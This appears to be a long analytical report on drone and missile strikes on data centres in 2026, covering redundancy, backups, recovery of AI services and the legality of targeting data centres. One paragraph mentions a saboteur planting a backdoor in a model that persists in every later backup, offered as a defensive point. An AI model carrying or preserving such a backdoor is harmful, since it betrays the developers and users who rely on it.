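Many systems stop working before the last zone fails. A database with a copy in each of three zones typically accepts a change only when a majority of the copies confirm it. This rule prevents the same airline seat from being sold twice when a network fault separates the zones. But if only one copy survives, it has no way to detect whether the other two are destroyed or out of contact, so it stops accepting changes even though it is undamaged. A database with three copies can lose one and keep working, and one with five can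 lose two.

| | Independent failures | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| All three zones fail | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| At least two zones fail | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 800 |

Yandex Cloud, a Russian cloud service, recommends using three zones so that majority rules like this one can work. Its customer guidance covers only the loss of one zone for a matter of hours.

In the UAE, Iran hit two of Amazon's three zones. In a status message of 3 March, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), Amazon said the third was operating normally but some services there had suffered because they depended on the other two. Amazon had to update its main storage service's software so that the service could run on what was left.

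Even the more cautious column of the table understates the risk from an attacker. Estimates of β come from records of storms, faults and mistakes, whereas an attacker who destroys one zone may deliberately target the others. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that a state attacks all of a provider's zones, and each zone has an independent 80 percent chance of being destroyed in the attack. A provider with one zone then has a 4 percent chance each year of losing everything. With three zones, the chance is 0.05 × 0.8³, or about 2.6 percent, so the two additional zones remove only about a third of the risk. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has reliable ones, so it is more useful to ask which sites a single attacker could reach.

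Yandex Cloud places its zones about 300 kilometres apart, far enough that a local storm or blackout should not hit two at once, but both Russia and Ukraine have drones that fly more than 1,000 kilometres. Light in a cable takes about 1.5 milliseconds to travel 300 kilometres one way, and some customers want zones closer together. Puzyrevskiy, in *Infrastructure updates*, announced that Yandex would open a new zone in 2026 near its existing site in the Vladimir region, with a delay of less than a millisecond between the two. This suits banks, which may want both zones to confirm a payment before it goes through. Data copies faster between closer zones, but one attacker can also hit both more easily.

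### Copying a model and replacing its chips

A connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy a terabyte of model weights in about 13 minutes, but replacing the machines that run the model takes much longer. After the strikes on Yandex, an industry source told Kommersant that new equipment would take up to six months to arrive (*В наших стойках выбыло*, 2026). If a developer stores its weights in three countries but has chips in only one, an attack on those chips would leave the trained model intact but could still interrupt the service.

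A developer needs spare inference capacity to protect the service. It can leave chips idle, which is expensive, or spread its users over several regions and keep some slack in each. It can also move chips from training to inference, since customers will not notice a week's delay to the next model. If that isn't enough, the developer can shorten replies, limit free users or switch everyone to a smaller model. Distance is less of a problem than it is for banks, because users who wait several seconds for an answer will hardly notice another tenth of a second on an undersea cable.

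On 2 November President Vladimir Putin ordered Russia's commercial data-centre operators to set aside 10 percent of their capacity for approved services that must survive attacks and internet shutdowns, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). Kommersant puts the whole Russian market at about 1,800 megawatts and the three Yandex sites that drones hit at about 12, 63 and 40. A tenth of the market would be 180 megawatts, more than the three sites' combined 115. The real reserve would be smaller, since Kommersant's total includes corporate and state data centres. Ordinary servers also cannot take over from AI chips, however much power they draw.

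Training has its own form of recovery. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the other numbers that the training program needs to continue from the same point. Developers already save checkpoints often, because a large cluster is always losing parts. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. If saving a checkpoint takes a time δ and interruptions come on average every M, a standard approximation for the best interval between checkpoints is

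T ≈ √(2δM)

For a save that takes one minute and an interruption every 180 minutes, T is about 19 minutes. Saving this often protects against a broken chip, but to protect against a missile, the developer also has to send checkpoints to another site. It can do this less often, because sites are destroyed much less often than chips fail. One copy a day would limit the lost computation to a day.

Continuing the run still requires a second cluster of similar size. Operators can move some AI work to smaller sites closer to users, but as Mint notes, such sites cannot replace the large clusters that train advanced models. Operators may be able to rescue the chips. Early reports suggested that the strikes had knocked out all three of Yandex's supercomputers, but Life.ru's *«Яндекс» вернул доступ к 97,16% данных в «облаке» после атак на дата-центры* later said that they were undamaged and that Yandex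 was setting them up at new sites. The article does not name its source for this, so it is weak evidence. If it is true, Yandex still had its most valuable chips but was short of buildings with power and cooling.

### When a customer's model stops answering

A customer can prepare to switch to another company's model. This works best if the customer has tested its tasks on both models, because instructions written for one may give poor results on the other. The second model should also run on a different cloud. The studies of correlated errors found that rival models share some mistakes, but even a very similar model is a good reserve against a power failure, because the failure does not depend on the models' answers.

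A backup provider may be overloaded just when everyone needs it. If one provider handles 50 percent of all requests and another handles 25 percent, and half of the first provider's customers switch to the second during an outage, the second provider's load doubles. A contract that guarantees capacity therefore protects a customer better than an account opened on the day of the attack.

Smaller local models don't depend on a provider. A model with 8 billion weights stored at 4 bits each takes up 4 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop. It will be worse than a frontier model at coding and factual questions, but it can still sort messages or summarise a document without an internet connection. Hugging Face's investigators used a much larger downloadable model in the same way when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on their company.

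Some work can continue without AI or even an app. When Yandex's systems failed in October, its taxi drivers accepted orders by phone call and received addresses by text message, according to Vedomosti. The company has since prepared three ways of working for different levels of disruption. In the worst case, it concentrates on finding a driver and passing on the order. Manual work depends on people who know how to do it, and a firm that replaced its dispatchers years ago may have none left. It also depends on the phone network, which needs its own backup power.

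### Amazon's customers, MiroHost and Yandex

During the attacks of 2026, Amazon customers in the Gulf who had a copy of their data in another region had their service interrupted. Some of those without a copy lost their data permanently.

Customers using Amazon's Bahrain region had time to act. On 2 March, about a month before the region's second zone failed, Amazon recommended that those who could back up data outside the region consider doing so, according to Pingoru. Other companies that ran their services on Amazon's cloud gave similar advice. In its notice *AWS* (2026), the data-storage company Snowflake told customers who already kept a synchronised copy elsewhere to switch to it. The database company MongoDB urged customers to move at once instead of waiting for repairs, but by then they could no longer modify their databases in Bahrain, according to the company's *Impaired Cluster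 Operations* (2026). A recovery plan that depends on the damaged region may become unusable before the customer decides to use it.

Even customers who had prepared for an outage had trouble recovering. Kong, which makes software for managing traffic between programs, tried to move its Middle East service to another region. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) shows that the move made progress once the Amazon services it relied on began to work again. A plan for leaving a region should work even when nothing in that region responds.

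MiroHost, Olshansky's company, had gone further and roughly doubled its computing capacity to create its reserve in three European Union countries. As a result, the loss of its Kyiv building left about 95% of its customers unaffected. This is the best result of the three, and it shows that an attack on a building need not cause a long outage. But MiroHost is a hosting company that can rent ordinary servers in Poland. A company that runs large AI models would have to buy a second set of scarce chips to double its capacity.

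Yandex had prepared for the wrong number of failures. According to Yandex Cloud's *Проблемы с сетевой доступностью 5 февраля 2020 года* (2020), the company disconnected one data centre several times a month to check that the others could handle its busiest load. If n equal sites must carry the full load after losing k of them, their total capacity has to be

n / (n − k)

times the load. Six sites that must survive the loss of one need 20 percent more capacity than the load. To survive the loss of three, they need 100 percent more. Yandex's sites were not equal, so this is only a rough guide, but it explains why a company can pass every drill and still fail. A person who knows Yandex's systems told the news site The Bell that losing one site need not be critical, that losing two causes serious problems and that losing three endangers core services, as reported in UA.News' *Drone strikes could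 have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*.

After the second strike, Yandex arranged for three competitors, Selectel, K2 Cloud and VK Cloud, to take in its customers quickly. Russia's digital ministry helped Yandex find more space, according to iXBT (2026). Irina Levova of the Institute for Internet Research told Vzglyad (2026), a pro-government newspaper, that even the largest technology company could not find enough free capacity at short notice. She recommended placing reserve servers at distant sites in advance. Moving customers to competitors did not put them out of range of attack. A drone hit a VK data centre on 18 October, though VK said its services stayed up.

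Yandex brought a new zone into service in 13 days, which it says normally takes months. Taxis and food deliveries were working again by 19 October and the main payment functions by the end of the month, according to Expert's *«Яндекс» заявил о невозможности восстановить часть данных в Yandex Cloud*. Yandex's file storage service, Disk, took several weeks to recover because engineers had to reassemble racks of drives and then rebuild damaged files from fragments. Disk had kept copies of each file at different sites, and by 30 November Yandex had not confirmed any case in which every copy was lost.

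Customers of Yandex Cloud did worse. In November the company said it had recovered 97.16 percent of their data but could not recover the rest, because the equipment was too badly damaged and the owners had no backups on its platform (Prime, *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ более чем к 97% данных в Yandex Cloud*, 2026). It also said that customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. These are Yandex's own figures, and they measure how much data was lost, not how many customers lost it. They are still enough to refute what Oleg Izumrudov, who heads a Russian storage industry group, told Kommersant on 9 October, that switching off 80 percent of the equipment would lose at most the latest unsynchronised changes (*«Яндекс» разводит «облака»*, 2026).

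Before the strikes, Yandex's customers had to turn on backups themselves. Backups are now on by default for new virtual machines, although they cost extra and customers can opt out. Had this default been in place before the strikes, it would have saved more data than a thicker roof, provided that the backups were at another site. In 2021 a fire at a large data centre in Strasbourg took more than 3.6 million websites offline, and many owners lost their data permanently because their backups were in the same building, according to the German broadcaster DW.

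### Laws that keep data at home

Data-localisation laws require certain data to stay in a country. Some demand only that one copy remain there, so the owner can keep another abroad. Others forbid the data to leave, which rules out a foreign backup. Governments adopt such rules for reasons such as keeping citizens' records away from foreign courts and spies, but keeping all of a country's data on its own territory exposes every copy to an attack on that territory.

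Data-residency rules can limit redundancy, most clearly in Russia. The country requires companies to store all data within its borders, according to the Associated Press report in Hürriyet Daily News, while Ukraine keeps critical data on servers in allied European countries. In the Gulf, Amazon and MongoDB told customers to choose a new region that satisfied their data-residency rules, but a firm that could lawfully store its data only in Bahrain had no such region.

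Ukrainian law kept many government records on servers inside the country until February 2022. About a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, parliament passed a law that let public bodies use cloud services, including services abroad. Amazon then sent suitcase-sized storage devices to Ukraine through Poland, and said in June 2022 that it had moved more than 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) of data for the government, universities and companies. Sending that much data over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would have taken about three months. If parliament had waited another month, officials would have been copying land and tax records during missile attacks on government buildings.

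Ukraine has relied on foreign clouds. Its digital minister told Reuters that the country is also moving digital infrastructure underground, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*.

Estonia keeps copies of important registers, such as those of land, population and companies, on government servers in a Luxembourg state data centre. Under a treaty signed in 2017, Estonia retains legal control of the data, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter the space without Estonia's permission. Estonia calls it a data embassy because embassies have similar protection. If an invader occupied Tallinn, the Estonian state could still prove who owned which house. The arrangement depends on the host staying friendly and out of the war. It also protects mainly records. To keep a national AI service running, the host would also have to provide chips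 and power.

Kenny Huang, who chairs Taiwan's network information centre, proposes a more general solution in CircleID's *The Kinetic Frontier*: a "Data Emergency Shelter Protocol" that would let companies move encrypted data to agreed safe countries during an armed conflict without breaking localisation laws. He argues that a company may now have to choose between obeying the law while its data is destroyed and saving the data at the risk of punishment. His proposal would have helped some customers in Bahrain, who had a month between the first damage and the loss of the region, but it would have been too late for anyone whose only copy was in the UAE zone that burned on the first day. A permanent right to keep an encrypted copy abroad would protect both groups, and the owner could keep the key at home.

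Russia may be relaxing its own approach in practice. The Russian outlet RBC reported that businesses are talking to the government about data centres in "friendly" countries, according to the Free Press Journal. A cloud executive told Kommersant that interest in Kazakhstan had grown, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*. Neither he nor the other sources named any company that had moved. Yandex Cloud's region in Kazakhstan has only one availability zone, so a customer who moved everything there would lose the protection of a second.

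American clouds rescued Ukraine's data, but RUSI questions whether a government that moves to one also exposes itself to attacks on the company that runs it. This could happen if an enemy treats the company as a target wherever it operates. Storing the data farther from the enemy reduces the danger, because Iran could reach Amazon's buildings in Bahrain far more easily than those in Virginia. The government would still depend on a foreign firm, so it should keep a copy it can use without that firm's permission.

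### What a second copy costs and what it exposes

Doug Madory of the security company Infoblox told Stokel-Walker that cloud companies already offer ways to spread work across regions, but that many customers ignore them because of the price and technical difficulty. The price depends heavily on what the customer wants to protect. Storing a terabyte in the cloud commonly costs between $20 and $25 a month, while renting eight AI chips at $3 an hour each costs about $17,500 a month, even if they sit idle. A small firm can therefore afford to save its records even when it can't afford to keep its service running. Rachyl Jones of Semafor, quoted in The Week's *Data centers*, calls duplicating data the cheapest way to protect it, which is probably true when only the data needs protecting.

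Yandex Cloud's guidance describes a compromise in which the main service runs in one zone and a second zone holds minimal resources, such as a copy of the database. This costs less than running everything twice, but switching to the second zone takes time. Hospitals and payment systems may need full duplication, but most offices can manage without their AI assistant for a few hours.

Extra copies also give thieves more targets. If a thief has an independent 2 percent chance of stealing a model's weights from any one site, the chance of at least one theft across three sites is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 percent. Encrypting an idle backup removes most of the risk it adds, as long as the key is stored elsewhere. Encryption helps less with a standby copy that must be ready to answer users, because the chips need the decrypted weights. The strictest security rules also conflict with fast recovery.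 A laboratory that limits its outgoing data to 100 kilobytes per second cannot send a model to another site in 13 minutes, so it has to place encrypted copies elsewhere before a crisis.

Copies can also preserve damage. If a saboteur plants a backdoor in a model and the developer notices six months later, every backup made in between contains it. The developer needs older versions that it can trace to a clean training run, kept where the people and programs that write new versions cannot alter them. Software that lets a program switch between models is another possible weakness. The attackers who corrupted LiteLLM, which does this, sought the keys to all of its users' AI providers.

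Unnoticed dependencies are harder to plan for. During its drill on 5 February 2020, Yandex moved traffic away from one data centre and isolated it from outside users. A minute later its internal DNS, the same kind of address system that failed at Amazon in 2025, slowed down at the remaining sites. Machines in the isolated data centre had begun sending address requests to the other sites. The caches at those sites did not hold the addresses, so they forwarded the requests to a central group of servers, which became overloaded. One large internal program had also failed to reduce its load as planned. Yandex Cloud's customers had trouble for two and a half hours, although the data centres were working.

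Yandex responded by promising to give its cloud service separate address servers. The drill harmed customers, but it exposed the dependency while engineers were watching and could reconnect the data centre. The drills' more serious shortcoming was that they took only one site offline. A company within range of an enemy's drones should practise losing as many sites as the enemy could hit in a week, along with its login system, its address servers and its staff's usual means of communication. It can begin with a simulation if a live test would endanger customers.

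### Who bears the loss

Immediately after the second strike, Yandex added a clause to its user agreement excluding liability for outages caused by drone strikes, shelling and other military action, according to 1news.az's *Yandex lost some Cloud customer data after strikes*. Yandex told RBC that the law already provided for such conditions, that many of its services already had them and that it was making its terms uniform. Such clauses are normal, though the timing of this one may look opportunistic. Amazon's standard agreement also excuses it from failures caused by war.

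Yandex waived its cloud fees until the end of October, and Amazon suspended billing in its UAE region, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Such waivers cover very little of a serious loss. If an online shop pays $2,000 a month for cloud service and loses $50,000 in sales each day it is down, a refund of the month's fee covers about an hour of lost sales.

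Ordinary property and business-interruption insurance usually excludes war, so an owner who wants cover for missile damage has to buy it separately, at a price that rises with the danger. It is harder to determine whether a cyberattack counts as war. The NotPetya malware, which Western governments attributed to Russia, spread from Ukraine in 2017 and damaged companies around the world. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance, but its insurers refused to pay because they considered the attack an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that the war exclusion did not apply, and Merck settled with the remaining insurers in 2024.

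Since 2023, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required standalone cyber policies sold there to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Insurers have good reason for this, because one attack on a shared cloud could produce thousands of claims on the same day. But the exclusion removes cover for the event that a single customer can do least to prevent. Even a policy that covers the attack may require the insurer and the customer to agree on which state was behind it, which can take months.

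A customer who kept no copy of its data therefore bears most of the loss, and the provider pays for its own buildings unless it has bought war cover. Customers have a strong reason to keep backups if they know about the exclusion before a loss occurs. Providers have a weaker reason to spread out their sites, because much of the harm from losing a region falls on people they do not have to compensate. Turning backups on by default corrects part of this problem at little cost. A regulator could also require providers to tell each customer plainly whether its data would survive the loss of a whole region.

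## When a data centre is a lawful military target

War clauses in contracts and insurance policies apply whether or not an attack was legal. Whether an attack is legal depends on the law of armed conflict, which binds the victim of aggression as much as the aggressor. The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it, but Iran, Israel and the United States are not. Its definition of a military objective still binds those three, because states universally accept it as customary law.

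An attack on a data centre that meets this definition can still be illegal for other reasons. Israel's military reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. Those servers might have met the definition, but bombing them would have been a use of force against the Netherlands, and a separate body of law governs the use of force between states.

### The two-part test

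Article 52(2) of the Protocol sets two conditions for a lawful military target. The object must "make an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either condition is civilian, and nobody may attack it.

"Dual-use" is a common label for things that both soldiers and civilians use, but the law of war does not recognise it as a third category, as Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026) points out. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the field, explains in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that the amount of civilian use does not affect an object's status. A power plant that supplies a command post contributes to military action even if civilians use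 nearly all its electricity.

An attacker must judge each object separately. Ukraine may not treat Russia's whole energy sector as one target, and by the same reasoning Iran may not treat Amazon as one. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* raises this problem about Ukraine's campaign of 21 strikes on a Russian online retailer. Some of the retailer's warehouses allegedly forwarded drone parts, but evidence about one warehouse did not make the whole company a lawful target.

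A data centre's contribution to military action must be real, but it can be indirect. In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Klaudia Klonowska and Schmitt consider this a fairly low threshold. A data centre that processes military intelligence would meet it, but one that only stores personnel records for park rangers would not, even if the rangers worked for a branch of the army.

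The advantage condition is stricter. The gain must be concrete and military, so political, economic and psychological gains do not count. Scaring investors away from the Gulf, which RUSI suggested was one of Iran's aims, would not qualify. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitration body, came close to a looser rule when it reasoned that few military advantages are more evident than effective pressure to end a war. Schmitt objects that this reasoning drops the requirement that the advantage be military. His objection is sound, because attacks on civilians can also pressure a government.

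The United States treats a wider range of objects as lawful targets than most states do, including those that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, such as oil exports that pay for the war. Most states and commentators consider the link between revenue and fighting too remote to make such exports lawful targets. An enemy that adopted the American view could use it to justify attacking American cloud companies' data centres, which earn a lot of money.

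### Present use, intended use and doubt

An ordinary commercial data centre usually becomes a military objective through the enemy's current use of it or through its purpose, meaning the enemy's intended future use. If an army has reserved a building for its targeting software, the attacker need not wait for the software to arrive. But the attacker needs evidence that would lead a reasonable commander to conclude that the army will use the building. Evidence that the army could convert it is not enough. This limit matters for AI because many sites with modern chips could switch to military work quickly.

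A cloud company's contract with an army is usually weak evidence that a particular data centre is a lawful target. Amazon has more than 900 data centres in over 50 countries, according to Moffett and Travers in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. Its share of the Pentagon's cloud contract shows that the Pentagon buys computing from Amazon, but not which buildings supply that computing. Klonowska and Schmitt therefore look at whether the building itself serves the military.

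Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach at the US Military Academy, give contracts more weight in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). They think a contract that provides for military use of equipment can be enough to show that an army intends to use it. The two positions are compatible if, for example, a provider leases a particular hall to an air force. Alcala and Nasu also suggest that powerful private servers might qualify as targets because of their capabilities, though they warn against presuming that such equipment is a target. If capability were enough, nearly every large AI site in an enemy country could become a target. Schmitt's rule against relying on possible conversion would prevent this.

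On the prevailing view, an attacker who is unsure whether an object is civilian must treat it as civilian. The Pentagon's law of war manual requires commanders to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. If an attacker knows that an army uses one of a provider's ten buildings, but not which one, a building chosen at random has a nine in ten chance of being civilian. Hitting the army's building by luck would not make the decision to attack lawful, because the attacker has to establish the target's status beforehand.

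No rule sets a required percentage of certainty. Klonowska and Schmitt say that the acceptable amount of doubt depends on what the attacker stands to gain, how likely the attack is to succeed and how much harm a mistake would do to civilians.

### Sites that run or train military AI

A data centre that runs an army's AI during a war is the clearest case of a lawful target. AI-assisted systems reportedly helped US forces identify, locate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours (Buzatu, 2026, *Bombing Clouds*). Destroying a data centre that ran such a system could directly slow the enemy's attacks. Some data centres do only or mainly military work. Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Pentagon, served by data centres in Des Moines and Northern Virginia, according to The Intercept. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting law professor at Harvard, told the publication that an enemy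 may target a data centre used solely or primarily for military purposes.

A site does not become a target just because it trained a military model in the past. Anthropic's Claude, for example, reportedly helped speed up American airstrikes on Iran, and Anthropic built it partly with chips at Project Rainier in Indiana. Bombing that site would not stop a finished model whose weights run elsewhere, so it would offer no definite advantage. Kalpouzos says that a site's status depends on the facts at the time of the attack. The site could become a target if, for example, engineers were using it to fine-tune the model's recognition of military objects.

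The difficult case is a site training the next version of a general model, because the army may not adopt that version. The Pentagon's manual does not require the military advantage to be immediate, so a wait of several months before the model could be used would not by itself rule out an attack. But the attacker would need evidence that the army intended to use that version. The army's use of earlier versions is relevant, but does not prove that it will adopt the next one.

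### Backed-up intelligence and the value of one strike

Suppose an army keeps the same intelligence files in three data centres. A strike on one of them may achieve very little. Let V be the military value of denying the enemy the files, n the number of copies, and a the chance that any copy the attacker did not hit is available when the enemy needs it. If the copies are independent, the expected value of destroying one is

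V × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹

If there are three copies and each of the other two has a 95 percent chance of being available, this is V × 0.05², or V/400. If there were no other copy, it would be V. The law doesn't use a formula like this, but commanders must consider what a strike will achieve.

Lawyers disagree about how to account for redundancy when judging whether a strike is lawful. Alcala and Nasu think that destroying one server may not offer the required definite military advantage if the same information exists elsewhere, in which case the server is a civilian object. Klonowska and Schmitt think that the strike still offers a definite advantage, but a small one, which makes it harder to justify civilian harm. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says that the attacker must assess the advantage independently of redundancy.

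The first two approaches will often produce the same result. If civilians depend heavily on the building, a strike on one of three copies is probably illegal, either because the building is civilian or because the harm is excessive. UNIDIR's approach could allow more strikes if it also applied when weighing civilian harm. That would be hard to justify, since the attacker would be claiming an advantage it did not expect.

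The calculation changes when an attacker targets several sites. Several states, including Britain, declared when they ratified the Protocol that military advantage means the advantage of an attack as a whole. A plan to destroy all three copies could therefore offer nearly the full value V, but the attacker would also have to count the civilian harm at all three sites.

Computing power is harder to duplicate than files. If a strike destroys a data centre that supplies a fifth of an army's AI capacity, the army loses that fifth until it finds other chips. Backups of the model's weights do not help without machines to run them, so a strike on scarce chips may offer a larger military advantage than a strike on stored data.

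### A site that hosts propaganda accounts

Kubo Mačák, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, told Politico that hosting fake social media accounts does not by itself make a data centre a military objective (quoted in UA.News, *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*). Propaganda may influence voters or weaken support for a war, but these are political effects. A data centre that also carried orders to troops could qualify because of those orders.

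NATO faced this question in 1999, when it bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade and killed 16 people. NATO said the station was part of the Serbian army's communications network. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN's tribunal for Yugoslavia recommended no investigation, but noted that experts might question the legality of the attack if the station's propaganda had been the only reason for it.

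Even if spreading propaganda could make a data centre a lawful target, Ukraine's strikes on Yandex would be hard to defend on this ground. Volodymyr Zelensky suggested that social media had improved after the strikes, and people shared a chart from the network company Cloudflare that showed a steep fall in bot traffic. But according to The National's *Russian bots and influence operations 'weren't disrupted by Ukraine strikes'* (2026), Cloudflare later said that search crawling had stopped while malicious bots had moved to other networks. The company said it had no evidence that the strikes disrupted social media manipulation.

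### A data centre with 5 percent military load

Suppose a building contains 1,000 racks of servers. An army's targeting software runs on 50 of them, and the other 950 serve a hospital group, a bank and thousands of small firms. Twelve people work there at night. A missile would probably start a fire that destroyed every rack.

If the 50 racks make an effective contribution to military action and losing them would hurt the army, the majority view treats the whole building as a military objective, even though their share is only 5 percent. The attacker must then apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel hold one of two views on what counts as civilian harm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the best-known supporter of the other.

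| Expected harm | US and Israeli view | Red Cross view |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction of the 950 civilian racks | Does not count | Counts |
| Deaths or injuries among the 12 workers | Count | Count |
| Damage to neighbouring civilian buildings | Counts | Counts |
| Foreseeable deaths among hospital patients | Count | Count |
| Customers who cannot use a banking app | Do not count as such | Do not count as such |

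If each rack costs $200,000, the civilian equipment is worth $190 million. An attacker who follows the US and Israeli view can ignore that sum because the racks are part of one indivisible target. An attacker who follows the Red Cross view must include it and must also consider ways to spare the civilian racks, such as blocking the army's access with a cyber operation or hitting only the part of the building that the army uses.

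The law has no formula for weighing dollars or lives against military advantage. If the 50 racks guide missiles at the attacker's cities, a strike may be lawful on either view. If they only schedule repairs to army trucks, the advantage is smaller, and the additional $190 million could make the harm excessive on the Red Cross view but not on the other.

The site's layout can matter more than the percentage of military use. If the army's 50 racks stood in a separate building on the same campus, only that building would be a military objective, and damage to the others would count as civilian harm on both views. Schmitt would apply the same rule to part of a single building if the attacker can identify that part and hit it precisely, though he acknowledges that this is a minority position. Even under his rule, a missile aimed at the army's racks would usually damage the other 950, because fire,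 smoke and water spread.

Moffett and Travers go further and argue that bombing a shared data centre risks being indiscriminate even if an army uses it, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. They rely partly on an expert manual under which a cyber attacker should use a more focused method if one is available. On the majority view, though, the building itself is a military objective, and the loss of civilian servers matters only to proportionality and precautions, if at all. Moffett and Travers's argument is strongest when the attacker has a realistic way to disable only the army's servers.

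Both views count indirect deaths that the attacker could reasonably foresee. If losing the hospital records delayed treatment for 2,000 patients and one in 1,000 died as a result, the expected toll would be two deaths. But an attacker may not know that the hospital uses the building. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute told The Intercept that even cloud providers may not know which services depend on a particular site. Secrecy about who uses a site makes some of the worst harm harder to foresee, although an attacker must still make feasible efforts to find out.

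Lawyers agree that inconvenience alone is not legally relevant harm, but they disagree on whether loss of a system's function ever is. Being unable to pay by card does not count unless it leads to something worse, such as serious hunger. Much of the disruption from the 2026 strikes, including failed payments and taxi bookings, therefore has little weight in the legal analysis.

Water supplies have additional protection. The Protocol restricts attacks on objects that civilians need to survive, even when the objects also have military value. Moffett and Travers suggest that this rule could cover a data centre that runs the software for a water system. The rule mainly concerns attacks meant to deprive civilians of what they need, so whether it covers a shared data centre is uncertain.

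The permissive American approach has a long history. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin write that most accounts of dual-use targeting begin with the 1991 Gulf War, when a US-led coalition bombed Iraq's electrical system and bridges. They argue that the United States has played a critical role in widening the range of dual-use objects that armed forces attack. American companies now own many of the data centres that other states could attack on the same reasoning.

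### The strikes on Amazon and in Tehran

Iran had already launched hundreds of drones and missiles at the UAE and Bahrain when it hit Amazon's sites, so it was in an armed conflict with both countries and the targeting rules applied. It is plausible that an armed force used the sites, but nobody has shown this publicly. The US government generally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on military premises, unless an official authorises another location. Klonowska and Schmitt think any military use was more likely to involve running AI than storing data, because nearby machines respond faster.

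Iranian media said the aim was to identify the sites' role in supporting enemy operations. If that was the aim, the attack was unlawful, because Iran had to establish that role before attacking. Klonowska and Schmitt think it more likely that Iran attacked because the United States or others might have been using the sites. In that case, whether the attack was lawful depends on how much doubt Iran had about that use. The damage in Bahrain in March raises a separate question, because the drone came down near the site and may have been aimed at something else.

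Moffett and Travers call Iran's strikes likely war crimes, while Klonowska and Schmitt say the available facts do not allow a definitive judgement. The two positions are closer than they appear, because Klonowska and Schmitt also say the strikes were illegal if no armed force was using the sites or was almost certain to use them later. On the public evidence, the strikes look unlawful, because Iran has not shown any military use that would overcome the presumption that a commercial building is civilian, though it may have had intelligence that it has not published. A court would also need proof of intent to convict someone of the war crime of attacking civilian objects, so an honest mistake about the target would not be enough.

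Iran's July attack on Amazon's site in Bahrain is harder to justify legally than the earlier strikes. Amazon's customers had moved elsewhere, and its Bahrain cloud region had been offline since April. Even if US military intelligence had used the site in March, Iran needed evidence that an armed force was still using it in July or was about to return. Without that evidence, destroying idle machines offered no definite military advantage.

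Iran described the April attack as retaliation for assassinations and the July attack as retaliation for US strikes on a nuclear plant. A reprisal is an otherwise illegal act meant to force an enemy to stop breaking the law of armed conflict. Customary law may still allow reprisals against civilian objects, but only if they are proportionate, are approved at a very senior level, and follow a demand, a warning and the failure of other measures. Schmitt wrote in July that the exchanges between Iran and its enemies had not met these conditions. In addition, a state may take reprisals only against the state responsible for the original violation, and Iran blamed the United States, not Bahrain, for the strikes on the plant.

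Iran's lists of technology companies raise the problem of treating a whole business as a target. The Revolutionary Guards accused 18 firms of helping to plan US strikes. If a firm did that work in a particular building, the building could be a military objective, but this would not make every office and data centre the firm owns a lawful target. The same reasoning applies to the Oracle data centre in Dubai that the Guards said they hit, if the attack happened.

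The attack on Bank Sepah's data centre in Tehran is equally hard to judge. Alleged ties between the bank and the Iranian military do not show what the data centre was used for. The attack could have been lawful if the computers there ran military logistics. The legal case for it would be weaker if they only processed soldiers' wages, and might depend on the American view that targets may include whatever sustains a war. Moffett and Travers found too little information to decide whether the US and Israeli strikes on data centres in Tehran were war crimes.

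### Russia's and Ukraine's justifications

Russia's Defence Ministry gave military reasons for most of its strikes on Ukrainian data centres. It claimed that De Novo, UkrSibbank and the centre in Dnipro processed intelligence, which would probably satisfy the first condition if true. It also claimed that Vodafone and other companies provided communications for Ukraine's armed forces, which could qualify too. The ministry's claims have little independent support.

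Russia said that Ukrainian military intelligence used a Datagroup site in Kyiv. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, disputed this, saying that data centres carry warnings of missile attacks and are not military targets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*. A site that carries civilian warnings can still be a military objective if an army also uses it. But the warnings matter to proportionality, because people who do not receive them may die. The strike on Datagroup killed four people in the area, and the wider attacks cut about 100,000 households off from the internet.

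Redundancy also weakens Russia's case. A Ukrainian official described the country's internet as highly decentralised, so military traffic can often take another route when one site fails. The loss of MiroHost's Kyiv building affected few of its customers. A military customer with similar backup arrangements would have lost little, so destroying the building would have given Russia only a small military advantage.

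Some of the aims Russian commentators describe for strikes on data centres are political rather than military. Rustem Klupov, a retired Russian colonel, told Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Data Centers to Cripple Digital Backbone of Ukraine’s Military Command* (2026) that the strikes interrupt the flow of information between command posts and frontline units, which would be a military gain. He also expected them to influence Ukraine's approach to negotiations. His opinion does not prove what Russia's commanders intended.

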